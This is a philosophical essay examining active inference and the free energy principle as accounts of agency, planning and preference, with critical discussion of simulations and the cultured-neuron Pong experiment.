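| Distinction | What decides it |
|---|---|
| Inert or active | Whether the particle has active states, through which its inside can affect its outside |
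| Dissipative or conservative | Whether random fluctuations in the particle's own states noticeably disturb its path |
| Ordinary or strange | Whether the active states directly influence the internal states |

The kinds are nested, since every strange particle is conservative and every conservative particle is active.

Nobody outside an inert particle could observe any inference inside it. Friston and colleagues give the interior of a black hole as an example. They argue that the free energy principle therefore avoids panpsychism, the view that everything has a mind, because claims about inference can concern only active particles. But this argument is only about what we can find out, so it leaves open what inert particles are like inside.

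Conservative particles are usually large, because the random jostling of a large body's parts averages out. We can predict what such a particle will do from what it has sensed alone. Friston and colleagues add that conservative particles break the symmetry between inside and outside, because the surroundings still fluctuate at random. This is a reply to the complaint that a pond also infers the state of its bacterium, but it is a weak one, because the asymmetry comes only from a difference in noise, and a cannonball in a gusty wind seems to have it too.

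In a strange particle, the active states can affect the internal states only by changing what the particle senses. The internal states therefore stand in the same position towards the particle's actions as towards the outside world, and the "belief" that we read off them covers both:

```
ordinary particle:  belief = p(e | s, a)
strange particle:   belief = p(e, a | s)
```

In an ordinary particle, the belief takes the action as given. In a strange particle, the action is one of the hidden causes of what the particle senses, so we can describe the particle as inferring what it is doing. We are still stipulating the belief, as we did for the air behind the wall.

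Friston and colleagues illustrate the idea with a fish that appears to an observer to be hunting for particles of food. On their reading, the fish "believes" only that the water carries it along in a way that happens to bring food to its mouth, and its movements make this belief come true. They also simulate an arm that works the same way. Its generative model assumes that a series of points attracts its finger, and its joints move to cancel the difference between predicted and actual sensations, producing movements that look like handwriting. One internal state responds to downward strokes both when the arm writes and when the system only receives visual input of the same movement, as if watching someone else write.

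That result suggests that a system can infer an action without recognising it as its own. Friston and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that such recognition would require deeper models.

The definition also seems to include some thermostats. In one electronic design, a circuit responds to the measured temperature and sets the heater's output in proportion. The heater affects the circuit only by warming the room. If the electronics have little enough noise, we can read the circuit's state as a belief about both the heater and the room, so the thermostat is a strange particle. Friston and colleagues grant thermostats a weak kind of "sentience", by which they mean behaviour based on inference. The thermostat would differ from an animal in how far ahead its model reaches, which they deliberately leave vague. They allow for some particles whose models reach only a moment ahead and which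 respond almost by reflex, as in chemotaxis, and for others whose models reach far enough ahead to make them curious.

### Expected free energy

To describe a system as choosing between futures, we need a way to score them. Variational free energy scores a belief against an observation that has already arrived, whereas expected free energy scores a course of action whose results have yet to come. Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, define it in a way that we can write as follows:

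```
G(a) = E[ ln p(e | a) − ln p*(e, s) ]
     = D( p(e | a) ‖ p*(e) )  +  E[ H(s | e) ]
               risk                ambiguity
```

*a* is a future course of action, *e* is what will happen outside the agent, and *s* is what the agent will sense. The agent's predictions are *p*, and *p\** is a probability distribution that represents its preferences. *E* averages over the predictions, *D* is the divergence used earlier, and *H* is entropy. Everything is conditional on what has happened so far. The second line assumes that *p* and *p\** agree about how the outside world produces sensations.

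Risk is how much the future the agent predicts differs from the future it prefers. Ambiguity is how uncertain its sensations would remain even if the state of the world were known. A course of action is more probable when the sum of its risk and ambiguity is lower.

Suppose someone is choosing between two routes home across a park. Her preferences give a probability of 0.9 to being on the path and 0.1 to being off it, and she doesn't otherwise care which route she takes. On the dark route, she predicts a 0.9 probability of being on the path, which matches her preferences, so the risk is zero. But she can see so little that the ground is equally likely to look like path or grass whether she is on the path or off it, so the ambiguity is ln 2, or about 0.69. On the lit route, she predicts a probability of only 0.8, which gives a risk of about 0.04, but she can always see where she is, so the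 ambiguity is zero. The lit route therefore has the lower expected free energy and is nearly twice as probable as the dark one, even though she is more likely to stray from the path if she takes it.

Da Costa and colleagues compare this preference for clear evidence to the "streetlight effect", in which someone who has lost her keys at night looks first under the lamp. The comparison supports expected free energy as a description of human behaviour, but minimising expected free energy isn't always sensible, since the keys may be in the dark.

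The score can also be split into extrinsic and intrinsic value. Extrinsic value is high when the agent expects to sense what it prefers, and intrinsic value is the amount it expects to learn about the world. An agent with only the extrinsic term would maximise expected utility, as in standard decision theory, while one with only the intrinsic term would act like a scientist picking the most informative experiment. Reinforcement learning researchers often add a separate bonus for exploration, and Da Costa and colleagues consider it an advantage that this single score includes both terms.

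### Where the curiosity comes from

*Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2021) argues that expected free energy, despite its name, is not just variational free energy averaged over the future, so a system that minimises free energy over time does not automatically explore.

Millidge and colleagues conclude that exploration does not follow from minimising free energy into the future. Their argument concerns complexity, the part of variational free energy that grows as an observation moves a belief. Its average over future observations is the amount the agent expects to learn, and this adds to the free energy. In a maze with food in one of two equally likely arms and a reliable sign that shows which, reading the sign would move the agent's belief by ln 2, or about 0.69, so an agent that minimised its average future free energy would have a reason not to read it.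 Expected free energy equals the average future free energy minus the expected gain in information, and this subtraction makes the agent curious. Millidge and colleagues propose a different quantity, based on the divergence between predicted and desired futures, that also rewards exploration.

Two later derivations, one by Friston and colleagues in their paper on particles and one by Da Costa and colleagues, avoid the problem by starting from the probability that the agent will take a given course of action, rather than from variational free energy. They show that the surprisal of that course of action equals its expected free energy. The proof requires that the agent have no random fluctuations. Da Costa and colleagues call such an agent "precise", meaning that a full enough description of what happens outside it would determine both what it senses and what it does. They think this holds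 for people, because people are large enough to obey classical mechanics.

However, the same assumption removes the ambiguity term. If events outside the agent fully determine what it senses, no uncertainty about its sensations remains, and expected free energy reduces to risk. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that the ambiguity term is redundant for conservative particles, and that they keep it in applications so that simulated agents will seek unambiguous situations. The derivation is sound within its limits, but it doesn't explain why the walker, whose eyes are unreliable in the dark, should prefer the lit route. For agents with noisy senses, minimising expected free energy looks more like a well-motivated modelling choice than a result of physics.

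### Temporal depth

Beni and Friston use the distinction between ordinary and strange particles to explain what makes behaviour purposeful. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr argued that a migrating bird acts purposefully because it follows a program, unlike a historical process such as evolution. Beni and Friston replace the program with temporal depth, which is how far ahead a system's generative model predicts the results of its own possible actions. This is a stricter requirement, because a program could make a bird fly south without the bird predicting anything.

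Beni and Friston's main example is a woman with a cup of tea. How fast the tea cools depends only on the present difference between its temperature and the room's. The woman adds cold milk because she expects it to make the tea drinkable, or takes a small sip to find out how hot it is. In terms of expected free energy, a scalded tongue is the outcome she wants to avoid, and the sip provides information. They define a goal as an intended future state that may never come about. On this definition, people can have goals but the weather cannot, because nothing in the weather models a future that might fail to happen.

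They treat evolution the same way. Natural selection acts on organisms that already exist, so it doesn't compare the results of mutations that have not occurred, even though biologists can write equations in which it minimises free energy. In their view, single cells also lack the advanced kind of agency, although a cell may contain several levels of organisation.

The criterion matches common opinion about these cases, but the reasons behind it are less secure. Beni and Friston call the tea "Markovian", meaning that its future depends only on its present state, and say that an agent's behaviour is not. But whether a system counts as Markovian depends on which variables we include in its state. If the woman's present state includes everything in her brain, her next state may depend only on that. A thick brick with a cool surface may still be hot inside from an hour ago, so its surface temperature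 alone won't predict its future. The woman is different because part of her present state represents possible futures and helps to determine what she does.

Beni and Friston also argue that we can represent the tea reliably without attributing expectations to it. Their criterion therefore depends on what a good model needs, which may be a fair guide to what happens inside a system but is not the same thing. They want a measure, rather than fixed categories, to separate kinds of goal-directedness, so they name no depth at which agency begins.

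### Reactive, sentient and intentional behaviour

Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023), in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, draw firmer lines. Behaviour is reactive if it involves no prediction of what will follow from an action. One of their examples is a system with a table that lists a value for every action in every situation, and that always takes the action with the highest value. Behaviour is sentient, in their technical sense, if the system chooses actions by their predicted effects on what it will sense. It is intentional if the system also works towards a particular end state. Intentional behaviour adds a penalty *C* for actions that lead away from that state:

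```
sentient behaviour:     p(a) ∝ exp(−G(a))
intentional behaviour:  p(a) ∝ exp(−G(a) − C(a))
```

They classify thermostats as merely reactive, and suggest that insects might be sentient and mammals intentional.

The system determines the penalty by working backwards from the end state. It lists every state from which it could reach the end state in one move, then every state from which it could reach one of those in one move, and so on until its present state appears on the list. It heavily penalises any move to a state from which it could no longer reach the end state in the remaining number of steps. Because the system only has to track which states can lead to which, without calculating the probability of every possible future, it can plan a long way ahead with little computation.

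Their first simulation is of the video game Pong and follows a laboratory experiment in which cultured neurons controlled the paddle. A ball bounces diagonally around a grid five squares wide and six high, and the agent can move a one-square paddle left or right or leave it where it is. It receives 30 on-or-off signals, one for each square. At the start, it has no information about what the signals mean or whether it controls the paddle. Whenever it misses the ball, the signals become random.

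The agent missed for about the first 150 of the 512 time steps, then began to produce rallies of up to seven hits, although nobody had rewarded it for hitting the ball. It had learned that some states were followed by unpredictable signals. It avoided these states because their ambiguity gave them high expected free energy, and they happened to be the states in which it missed. Because the agent looked only one step ahead, it did worse in a wider and lower box, where it needed to start moving earlier. Learning took about twice as long there, and its rallies reached at most four hits. Friston and colleagues then made hitting the ball an intended end state. This version produced rallies of four to six hits after about a minute of simulated time and played fluently after about three minutes.

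The second simulation is a maze of white and black squares. The agent can sense only the colour of the square it is on, and black squares are surprising to it, like a shock to the foot. It first explored the whole maze, not returning to a square until it had visited the rest, because every new square offered information. Friston and colleagues then gave it a destination. With a mild preference for white squares, it took a short cut across a black one, but with a strong preference it found a permitted route of about 20 steps.

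For the third, they used a version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, with four coloured balls on three towers and 360 possible arrangements. Two agents attempted the same 100 problems, with 12 moves allowed for each. One had only a preference for outcomes that resembled the target, and it solved no problem that needed more than four moves. The other had the target as an intended end state and solved all 100, including problems that needed eight moves or more.

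These results show that working backwards from a goal is very effective when a system has a good map of what leads to what. Computer scientists have relied on this for decades, so the results give little independent support to the claim that intentional behaviour is a distinct kind of behaviour. Friston and colleagues also say that reinforcement learning cannot explain sentient or intentional behaviour, but the simulations compare active inference agents only with each other, not with a reinforcement learner. Da Costa and colleagues hold that any reinforcement learning algorithm that meets their assumptions can be rewritten as active inference and produce the same behaviour. If so, behaviour alone can't show which framework is right.

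The agents' standards of success also came from outside the agents. The first Pong player received no reward, but the experimenters decided that a miss would produce noise. If a hit had produced the noise, the same agent would presumably have learned to miss.

Friston and colleagues' category of intentional behaviour may pick out a useful kind of planning, but it doesn't match the ordinary idea of acting with an intention. A satellite navigation system that searches backwards from a destination over an accurate map seems to qualify. Friston and colleagues say that a baby, by definition, could not act intentionally, because it has no precise model of the hidden states of the world.

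### Two proposals from 2026

A hungry person walks to the kitchen because she wants food and thinks the fridge is there. Her action follows from a desire and a belief. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, take this account of action from the philosopher Donald Davidson and use it to develop three criteria for agency in AI. They consider the usual criteria, autonomy and goal-directedness, too crude to capture what people mean by agency.

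- **Intentionality:** the system acts on its own beliefs and desires.
- **Rationality:** its actions follow from its understanding of the world.
- **Explainability:** an observer can trace its actions to those internal states.

On this account, an active inference agent's beliefs are the probabilities it assigns to hidden states, and its desires are its prior preferences. It acts rationally by minimising expected free energy. An observer can inspect each of these to explain what the agent did.

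Wilson and colleagues run their test in a T-shaped maze, where the agent can go left, right or down to a cue, and may find cheese or a shock. They alter the agent's generative model and measure its empowerment, which is the most information its choice of action could carry about what it will observe next. They report that this measure distinguishes agents with no, intermediate and high agency.

Empowerment can grow with knowledge. If the agent doesn't know where the cheese is, going left and going right each offer an even chance of cheese or a shock. Its choice only determines whether it visits an arm or the cue, so its empowerment is 1 bit. Once it has learned from a reliable cue where the cheese is, each of the three actions has a different predictable result, and empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Wilson and colleagues argue that as agents get better at seeking information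 in this way, people will have to rely less on outside restrictions to control them and more on adjusting their preferences.

Empowerment seems to measure opportunity as much as agency. A prisoner in a bare cell has fewer distinguishable options than a computer that operates a hundred road signs, but he isn't less of an agent. The rationality criterion can't tell agents from other systems, because no behaviour could violate it. Wilson and colleagues say an active inference agent is always rational given its generative model, so we must attribute any strange behaviour to unusual preferences or mistaken beliefs. Explainability is more useful if it means that internal states cause the action. If it means that observers can understand the system, it is a fact about the observers, and a creature wouldn't stop being an agent because its brain was hard to study.

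López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, arrive at anticipation from theoretical biology. They start from organisms that build the very structures that make their own activity possible, such as enzymes and membranes. These structures act, decay and get rebuilt at different speeds, so an organism's self-production has to extend over time. López-Díaz and Gershenson argue that an organisation of this kind contains a primitive form of anticipation, and they distinguish four conditions:

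- **Autonomy:** the system regenerates its own constraints from within while exchanging matter with its surroundings.
- **Goal-directedness:** its activity tends to maintain its viability.
- **Agency:** it regulates its relation to its environment in anticipation of possible futures.
- **Open-endedness:** it can reconstruct the norms and the means of sensing and acting that define its future viability.

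On this view, agency requires more than self-maintenance, and a system can be autonomous and goal-directed without being an agent. López-Díaz and Gershenson object that accounts based on stability alone would count flames, hurricanes and thermostats as agents, and they cite Barandiaran and colleagues' 2009 definition as an example. The objection is unfair to that definition, which requires an individual with norms of its own, but it is a reason to doubt any account that requires only stability.

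López-Díaz and Gershenson also criticise accounts based on free energy, because a pendulum, a power grid and a candle may all fit the same kind of statistical description as an organism. They therefore use active inference only as a modelling tool, once other evidence has shown that a system regenerates itself. Wilson and colleagues treat active inference as the basic structure of agency, and a system could meet their criteria with preferences set by a programmer. On López-Díaz and Gershenson's account, that system would lack the organisation that is supposed to produce anticipation.

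The difficult step in the biological argument is from rebuilding to anticipating. A cell that makes an enzyme at a constant rate will have it available in an hour, but that doesn't mean the cell has predicted anything. To count as anticipation, the rate of production would have to vary with something that indicates what the cell will need.

### Real and apparent planning

Friston and colleagues repeatedly write that strange particles "look as if" they plan. They use this wording because an outside observer has access only to a particle's blanket and so can never confirm what its internal states are doing. They also cite the complete class theorem from statistics, which they take to mean that for any behaviour and any preferences, some set of prior beliefs makes the behaviour optimal. For example, walking into a wall would be optimal for someone who preferred to be on the other side and believed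 that the wall was mist.

If a system only had to appear to plan, the condition would exclude almost nothing. A modeller who is free to choose which beliefs to attribute to the governor could describe it as planning, just as modellers have already described it as predicting.

The division into reactive and sentient behaviour, by contrast, depends on what happens inside the system. A system that uses a table of values and one that plans might take the same route through a familiar maze. If we block a corridor and show both systems the change, the planner can work out a new route at once, while the table-based system has to relearn its values through trial and error. The inside of a system can be investigated, although the mathematical definition of a blanket suggests otherwise. Friston and colleagues themselves mention brain imaging and post-mortem studies, and a programmer can inspect the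 internal states of a simulated agent.

Defining agency as inference about the future therefore requires that the system actually plan, though only in a modest sense. The system must contain some process that varies with the likely results of different actions, and altering that process must alter what the system does. The system doesn't need conscious thought or a picture of the future. The causal reading of Wilson and colleagues' third criterion comes close to this requirement.

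### The bacterium

On this understanding, *E. coli* probably isn't an agent. When it swims up a sugar gradient, it responds to whether the concentration has risen or fallen in the recent past. Rising sugar makes it likely that more lies ahead, so it is usually better to keep going. But nothing in the cell needs to compare the results of running and tumbling, because natural selection has already favoured cells that respond in this way.

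*E. coli* may fail an earlier condition too. A strange particle has to be conservative, but a bacterium is so small that collisions with water molecules knock it off course, and the timing of its tumbles is partly random. This seems a poor reason to deny that it is an agent, since an animal that sometimes chose its direction at random would still be acting.

Other cases are harder to classify. If a bacterium lived where one sugar usually arrives an hour before another, and began making the enzymes for the second sugar as soon as it met the first, it would be preparing for a future that might not come. Withholding the second sugar would test this. Such behaviour seems to fit the biological idea of anticipation, but it would not be planning as Beni and Friston understand it, because the cell would have a single built-in expectation and no alternatives to weigh.

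Defenders of the planning condition can accept that it excludes bacteria. Beni and Friston mostly use it to separate advanced agency from simpler kinds of goal-directedness, and excluding bacteria is not a problem for that purpose. It is a serious drawback in a minimal definition, however, because bacteria sustain themselves and can fail by their own standard, while the condition still counts a satellite navigation system as an agent even though it has nothing at stake in the journey.

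## Goals as predictions

An active inference agent has a prior preference, a probability distribution over outcomes that serves as its goal. Supporters of active inference often say that such an agent expects the outcomes it prefers and acts to make that expectation come true. *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction* (Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein, 2024) quotes a description of this as planning turned on its head. The agent assumes that it has reached its goal and infers which actions most probably got it there, rather than working out how to reach it.

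The word "expect" seems wrong here. A woman who wakes in a freezing cabin wants to be warm, but she knows she is cold and will stay cold unless she lights the stove.

### Being cold and expecting warmth

An agent that plans can avoid the contradiction by keeping its belief about the present, its forecast for each action and its prior preference as separate distributions. Suppose the woman is almost certain that she is cold now. She predicts that the cabin will be warm in an hour with probability 0.9 if she lights the stove and 0.05 if she stays in bed. Her prior preference gives warmth a probability of 0.95, regardless of these forecasts. She lights the stove because that brings her forecast closest to her preference, and she does so without believing that she is already warm.

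Simpler agents, such as the simulated arm that produced handwriting, have no separate preference. A prediction about the present serves as the goal, so it has to persist despite contrary evidence. Suppose a heating controller predicts 20 degrees and its sensor reads 14. Its estimate is a weighted average of the two. If the sensor has three times the weight of the prediction, the estimate is 15.5, which leaves a gap of 1.5 degrees between estimate and reading. If the prediction has nine times the weight of the sensor, the estimate is 19.4 and the gap is 5.4. Heating the room closes the gap. The controller can therefore act only if its estimate of the temperature is partly false, so it is a poor model of a person who knows they are cold.

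The technical sense of "surprise" causes a similar difficulty. Murray-Smith and colleagues note that in active inference the word applies only to what is both unexpected and undesirable. Their example is a person with a body temperature of 35 degrees. But a doctor would expect that reading from someone just pulled out of an icy lake. It is surprising only relative to a distribution that favours healthy temperatures whatever has just happened.

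An agent that treats its goals as facts about the future and reasons backwards from them can also plan badly, because it can become too optimistic. Suppose a walker assumes that she got home, and the shortest way there crosses a rotten bridge. If she crossed it and got home, the bridge must have held, so crossing can look safer than it is. Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, explain that ordinary inference lets a plan rely on lucky events that the agent's actions can't bring about. They adopt a correction, developed by Lázaro-Gredilla and others, that penalises such plans.

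### Typical outcomes and targets

We might call a distribution "preferred" because it summarises what a system typically does, or because it is a built-in target that guides the system's behaviour. Suppose a tenant's faulty heater leaves her flat cold on seven winter evenings in ten. A summary of her evenings gives cold a probability of 0.7, while her target might give it 0.1. If we mistook the summary for her preference, we would conclude that she likes being cold. Unlike the summary, which only records the result, her target also helps to explain her behaviour, because it is one of the causes. If it changed, she would do something different.

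A target also makes lasting failure possible, which any account of norms must allow for. The tenant can miss her target every evening for years, but she can't depart from her typical behaviour for that long, because what she does every evening becomes typical.

Some arguments for active inference switch from one meaning to the other. Da Costa and colleagues begin with the actual probabilities of everything an agent and its surroundings might do. They interpret the probabilities of future events, given the agent's history, as its preferences, and the probabilities of the same events, given its history and a particular course of action, as its predictions. On this definition, the tenant's "preferences" for this evening are what a well-informed neighbour would forecast before knowing what she will do, and the neighbour would mostly forecast cold. But when Da Costa and colleagues explain how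 to build an agent, they have the designer specify a preference model and say that a user can encode the agent's goals in it. The same symbols now stand for a target. Their derivation shows that, under their assumptions, behaviour fits the equation for expected free energy when the "preferences" summarise that behaviour, but not that any organism compares its forecasts with a separate target.

A more familiar argument makes the same inference. Living things stay within a narrow range of states, so states outside that range are improbable for them and therefore have high surprisal. The conclusion is that living things must be acting to avoid surprisal. But the premise only describes what organisms typically do, and it is equally true of a pebble on the sea bed, whose temperature hardly varies. To show what guides organisms, we need evidence that something inside them controls their behaviour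 by reference to that range. The gap is easy to miss because a healthy body's typical temperature is almost the same as its target temperature.

### Matching a preference and maximising a reward

An agent that has a target distribution and always succeeds may still not typically produce that distribution. Suppose an agent has two possible actions and can be cold, comfortable or hot, with preferred probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. It observes its state perfectly, so there is no ambiguity, and its expected free energy is just the divergence of its forecast from its preference.

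| Action | Chance of cold, comfortable, hot | Divergence from preference (lower is better) | Expected log-preference (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee comfort | 0, 1, 0 | 0.223 | −0.223 |
| Reproduce the preference | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0 | −0.639 |

An agent that maximises expected log-preference treats the logarithm of each preferred probability as a reward, which is −0.223 for comfort and −2.303 for cold or heat. It guarantees comfort, because any chance of cold or heat lowers the average. An agent that minimises divergence chooses to be cold one time in ten and hot one time in ten. The difference comes from the last term of this equation:

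```
D( p ‖ p* ) = −E[ ln p* ] − H(p)
```

Here *p* is the forecast, *p\** is the preference, and *E* averages over the forecast. The cross-entropy, −E[ln *p\**], is the maximiser's score with its sign reversed. *H(p)* is the entropy of the forecast, so for a given cross-entropy, more uncertain outcomes give the matching agent a lower divergence. Guaranteed comfort has a cross-entropy of 0.223 and zero entropy, so its divergence is 0.223. Reproducing the preference has a cross-entropy and an entropy of 0.639, so its divergence is zero.

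Maximising seems clearly better for heating, since people don't want a heater that leaves them cold one evening in ten. Matching makes more sense for meals, because someone may want curry often and soup occasionally. But a maximiser could behave the same way if its reward for a meal depended on what it had eaten recently, so a taste for variety doesn't show that preferences are probabilities.

Nuijten and colleagues prove that if the preferred probability of each outcome is proportional to the exponential of its reward, minimising cross-entropy is the same as maximising expected reward. Minimising divergence gives the same result when every action has one certain outcome, because the entropy is then zero. In the example, actions certain to lead to cold, comfort and heat have divergences of 2.303, 0.223 and 2.303, which are the rewards with their signs reversed.

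When outcomes are uncertain, the difference can be large. Nuijten and colleagues ran each method for 1,000 episodes in several simulated worlds. In Wumpus World, a hunt for gold among hidden dangers in which the agent sometimes slips, agents that minimised divergence succeeded in 24.0 per cent of episodes, and agents that maximised expected reward succeeded in 5.5 per cent. On a frozen lake with hidden holes, the divergence minimisers succeeded in 50.0 per cent and the reward maximisers in 54.5 per cent, which is not a reliable difference. The Wumpus World result doesn't show that matching is the better aim, because both kinds of agent had the same preferences and were judged on whether they succeeded. Minimising divergence gives credit for uncertain outcomes, which may have helped by sending agents to places they would otherwise have avoided.

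The scale of the rewards also matters to a matching agent, because it affects how sharp the preference is, and that sharpness determines how much variety the agent aims for. Doubling every reward does not change what a maximiser of expected reward chooses, but it changes the corresponding preference to about 0.015, 0.970 and 0.015. A matching agent would then choose the action that guarantees comfort, which has a divergence of about 0.03, over the more varied action, which has a divergence of about 0.22.

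The example also shows why we can't infer an agent's target from its typical outcomes alone. The maximiser is comfortable every time, although its target gives comfort a probability of only 0.8. An agent's typical outcomes match its target only if the agent is trying to match the target and its surroundings allow it to.

### Soft and hard preferences

A hard preference puts nearly all its probability on one outcome, while a soft preference spreads it more evenly. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, compared the two in simulated agents on a grid of nine squares. Each agent started in the top left corner and had four moves to reach the bottom right corner. It could tell which square it was on but had to learn where its moves would take it. Some agents had a single fixed preference, hard or soft, centred on the goal. Others had a different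 preference for each time step, also hard or soft, which together marked out a route. Torresan and colleagues call this goal shaping. Ten agents of each of the four kinds made 200 attempts each.

With a marked route and hard preferences, every agent reached the goal on every attempt from the eighth onwards. With a marked route and soft preferences, some agents still failed occasionally after the main period of learning. Unguided agents, which had no marked route, learned more slowly. Their success rate fell sharply at around the 50th attempt, then recovered to at least 60 per cent on most attempts. Unguided agents with soft preferences did marginally better than those with hard ones. The unguided agents discovered all six possible routes, while the guided agents mostly kept to one. Torresan and colleagues suggest that unguided agents might therefore cope better if something blocked a route,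 but they did not test this.

The unguided agents made mistakes partly because their scoring gave credit for uncertain outcomes. Suppose a fixed preference gives the goal a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01, and lower divergence from this preference is better. If an agent is sure that a move will take it to a particular wrong square, the divergence is about 4.6. If it considers all nine squares equally likely, the divergence is only about 1.9. A familiar four-step route that crosses three other squares before reaching the goal has a total divergence of about 13.9, while four steps of complete ignorance total only 7.6. An unfamiliar sequence of moves can therefore score better than one that the agent knows will succeed. An agent that maximised expected log-preference would instead choose the familiar route, which scores −13.9 against −16.4 for the unfamiliar one.

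Other parts of the calculation partly offset this effect in the simulated agents. Torresan and colleagues also see the effect as useful because it pushes agents to try moves they know little about, but it is still odd for an agent to count its own ignorance as progress towards its goal.

Torresan and colleagues conclude that specifying a preference distribution amounts to designing a reward function. In their view, minimising free energy produces goal-directed behaviour only if somebody also specifies a suitable preference.

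### Cultured neurons and Pong

Researchers cannot write a preference distribution into living neurons, so *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) relied instead on the idea that a network that minimises free energy will avoid unpredictable input. The team grew cortical neurons from mouse embryos and human stem cells on arrays of electrodes. *Playing Brains*, a paper on the ethics of the experiment, gives the number of cells as about a million per array. A computer ran a simple version of Pong. Eight electrodes stimulated the culture, and the location and rate of the pulses indicated where the ball was. Activity in one region moved the paddle up, and activity in another moved it down.

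When the paddle hit the ball, the culture received a brief, regular burst of stimulation on all the electrodes. When it missed, the culture received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and the ball then set off in a random direction. Kagan and colleagues predicted that the cultures would learn to hit the ball, because hitting it kept their input predictable.

The researchers analysed 399 sessions of 20 minutes, comparing the first five minutes with the rest. In 239, a culture played with full information. The others were controls, in which the electrodes had no cells on them, the culture received no information about the ball, or random noise moved the paddle. Only the cultures with full information improved, and in the later period their rallies were longer on average than those of every control group. Other measures were less consistent. The mouse cultures, for example, did not miss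 significantly fewer serves than the electrodes without cells. The human cultures also started worse than some of the controls, which makes their improvement look larger, although they still finished ahead. The 239 sessions came from only 20 cultures, so the biological sample was fairly small.

Another 486 sessions compared three kinds of feedback. Some cultures received unpredictable stimulation after a miss, as before. Others received silence for the same length of time, and then the ball restarted in a random direction. For the rest, the ball bounced back and play continued. Only the cultures that received unpredictable stimulation improved significantly during a session. In the later period they did best, followed by the cultures that received silence. This is good evidence that feedback matters, since all three groups received information about the ball.

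The experiment is weaker evidence that the neurons were minimising surprise. Kagan and colleagues used the unpredictability of the neurons' firing as a stand-in for surprise. As they had predicted, it was lower during play than at rest and rose after the unpredictable stimulation. But once adjusted for the amount of activity, it was even higher after silence, from which the cultures learned less. If cultures learn by avoiding whatever makes their own activity unpredictable, silence should have worked at least as well. Kagan and colleagues point out that the unpredictability of the firing need not follow that of the input. This weakens the objection, but it also makes the firing a less reliable measure of surprise. The experiment also doesn't rule out a simpler explanation, that unpredictable stimulation disrupts whatever connections are in use, so the culture keeps changing until it settles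 into a pattern that triggers less disruption.

Friston and colleagues later explained that the experimenters could not use rewards because nobody knows what a culture finds rewarding. They claim that a supporter of the free energy principle does know that a culture finds surprise aversive. This claim again depends on which meaning of "preferred" we use. If preferences summarise what the culture typically does, then by definition it rarely enters surprising states. But a culture that often misses also often receives unpredictable stimulation, so by that standard the stimulation isn't very surprising. If the preference is a target, the claim is a hypothesis about neurons, and the experiment is one test of it.

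Much of the public criticism concerned the word "sentience", which Kagan and colleagues used to mean being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre called the results interesting and important, but described them as simple circuit responses, not science-fiction intelligence. Friston and colleagues acknowledge the dispute and reply with their technical definition of sentient behaviour. Based on their simulations, they suggest that the cultures may be sentient in this sense but do not work towards a particular end state. They also cite later work in which a free energy model predicted changes in the activity and connections of cultured neurons. This is stronger support because the predictions could have been wrong.

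Another later study, *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, compares how much experience is needed by cultures from both species and by deep reinforcement learning, which trains artificial neural networks by reward. Even if the cultures need less, this wouldn't show whether they learn by avoiding surprise.

### The dark room

A culture that missed the ball in the silent condition received a few seconds of perfectly predictable input. If its only goal had been predictable input in the short term, missing would have served that goal. Critics of the free energy principle raise the same problem about animals and people, asking why they don't find a dark, quiet room and stay there if they act to minimise surprise.

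Karl Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied in 2012 that surprise depends on the agent's model. An animal whose model gives a high probability to regular meals will find hunger surprising, so it will leave the room to look for food. This removes the contradiction, but only if the animal's time in the room doesn't change the relevant part of the model. Suppose someone estimates the probability of going hungry by counting days, and starts with one hungry day out of 100. The surprisal of a hungry day is then about 4.6, using natural logarithms. If she could survive 900 hungry days in the room, the probability would rise to about 0.9 and the surprisal would fall to about 0.1. She would then expect hunger and have no reason to leave. The reply therefore works only if the agent has a target that experience doesn't change, as well as a model that learns.

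Another reply is that a dark room is predictable only for a while. Thirst and hunger soon produce unusual bodily states, so an agent that minimised surprise over a longer period would leave the room. But a corpse is also very predictable over a long period. To count death as a bad outcome, the agent needs a distribution that gives being alive a high probability, and that distribution is again a preference and not just a forecast.

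Curiosity offers a different solution. An agent that minimises expected free energy values information, so it has a reason to leave a dark room once there is nothing left to learn there. In a test by Nuijten and colleagues, agents could leave a grid at once for a reward of 1, or check which of three rocks were valuable before collecting any. All the agents that put no value on learning about the rocks went straight to the exit. Those that valued this information checked the rocks, collected 98.7 per cent of the good ones and earned an average reward of 4.01.

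However, Millidge and colleagues showed that curiosity doesn't follow from minimising variational free energy over time. A preference for unambiguous evidence doesn't give an agent a reason to leave the dark room either. Someone in total darkness sees the same blackness whatever is in front of her, so her visual sensations aren't ambiguous in the technical sense. An agent that has explored its whole world has nothing left to be curious about, and will go back to the dark room unless it prefers something else.

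The philosopher Colin Klein argued in 2018 that the dark room problem is serious. In his view, solutions that rely on prediction alone either fit the evidence badly or require too much computation, and the free energy principle avoids these faults only by being a highly idealised model. The replies show that an agent can minimise expected free energy without staying in the dark room. But it leaves mostly because of the preferences we have given it, and minimising surprise doesn't explain why it has those preferences.

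### Has desire been explained or relabelled?

Philosophers often distinguish beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. In Elizabeth Anscombe's 1957 example, a man goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose the man buys margarine. If the detective has written "butter", he should correct his list. If the shopper's list says "butter", the list is fine but he has bought the wrong thing. A belief is like the detective's list because it is supposed to fit the world, while a desire is like the shopper's list because the person tries to make the world fit it.

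An agent that plans by active inference has both forecasts and preferences. When a forecast turns out to be wrong, the agent corrects it. When a forecast differs from a preference, the agent keeps the preference and looks for a different action. Forecasts and preferences are therefore different kinds of state, even though both are probability distributions.

The heating controller is harder to classify, because its single prediction is partly revised to match the sensor reading and partly causes the room to change. People sometimes seem to be in a similar position. Someone who believes she is a good chess player might practise to make the belief true, or might protect it by never playing anyone strong. Both remove the mismatch between what she predicts and what she observes, but if she wants to play well, only practice helps. A theory with only one kind of state needs some further way to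 distinguish the two responses.

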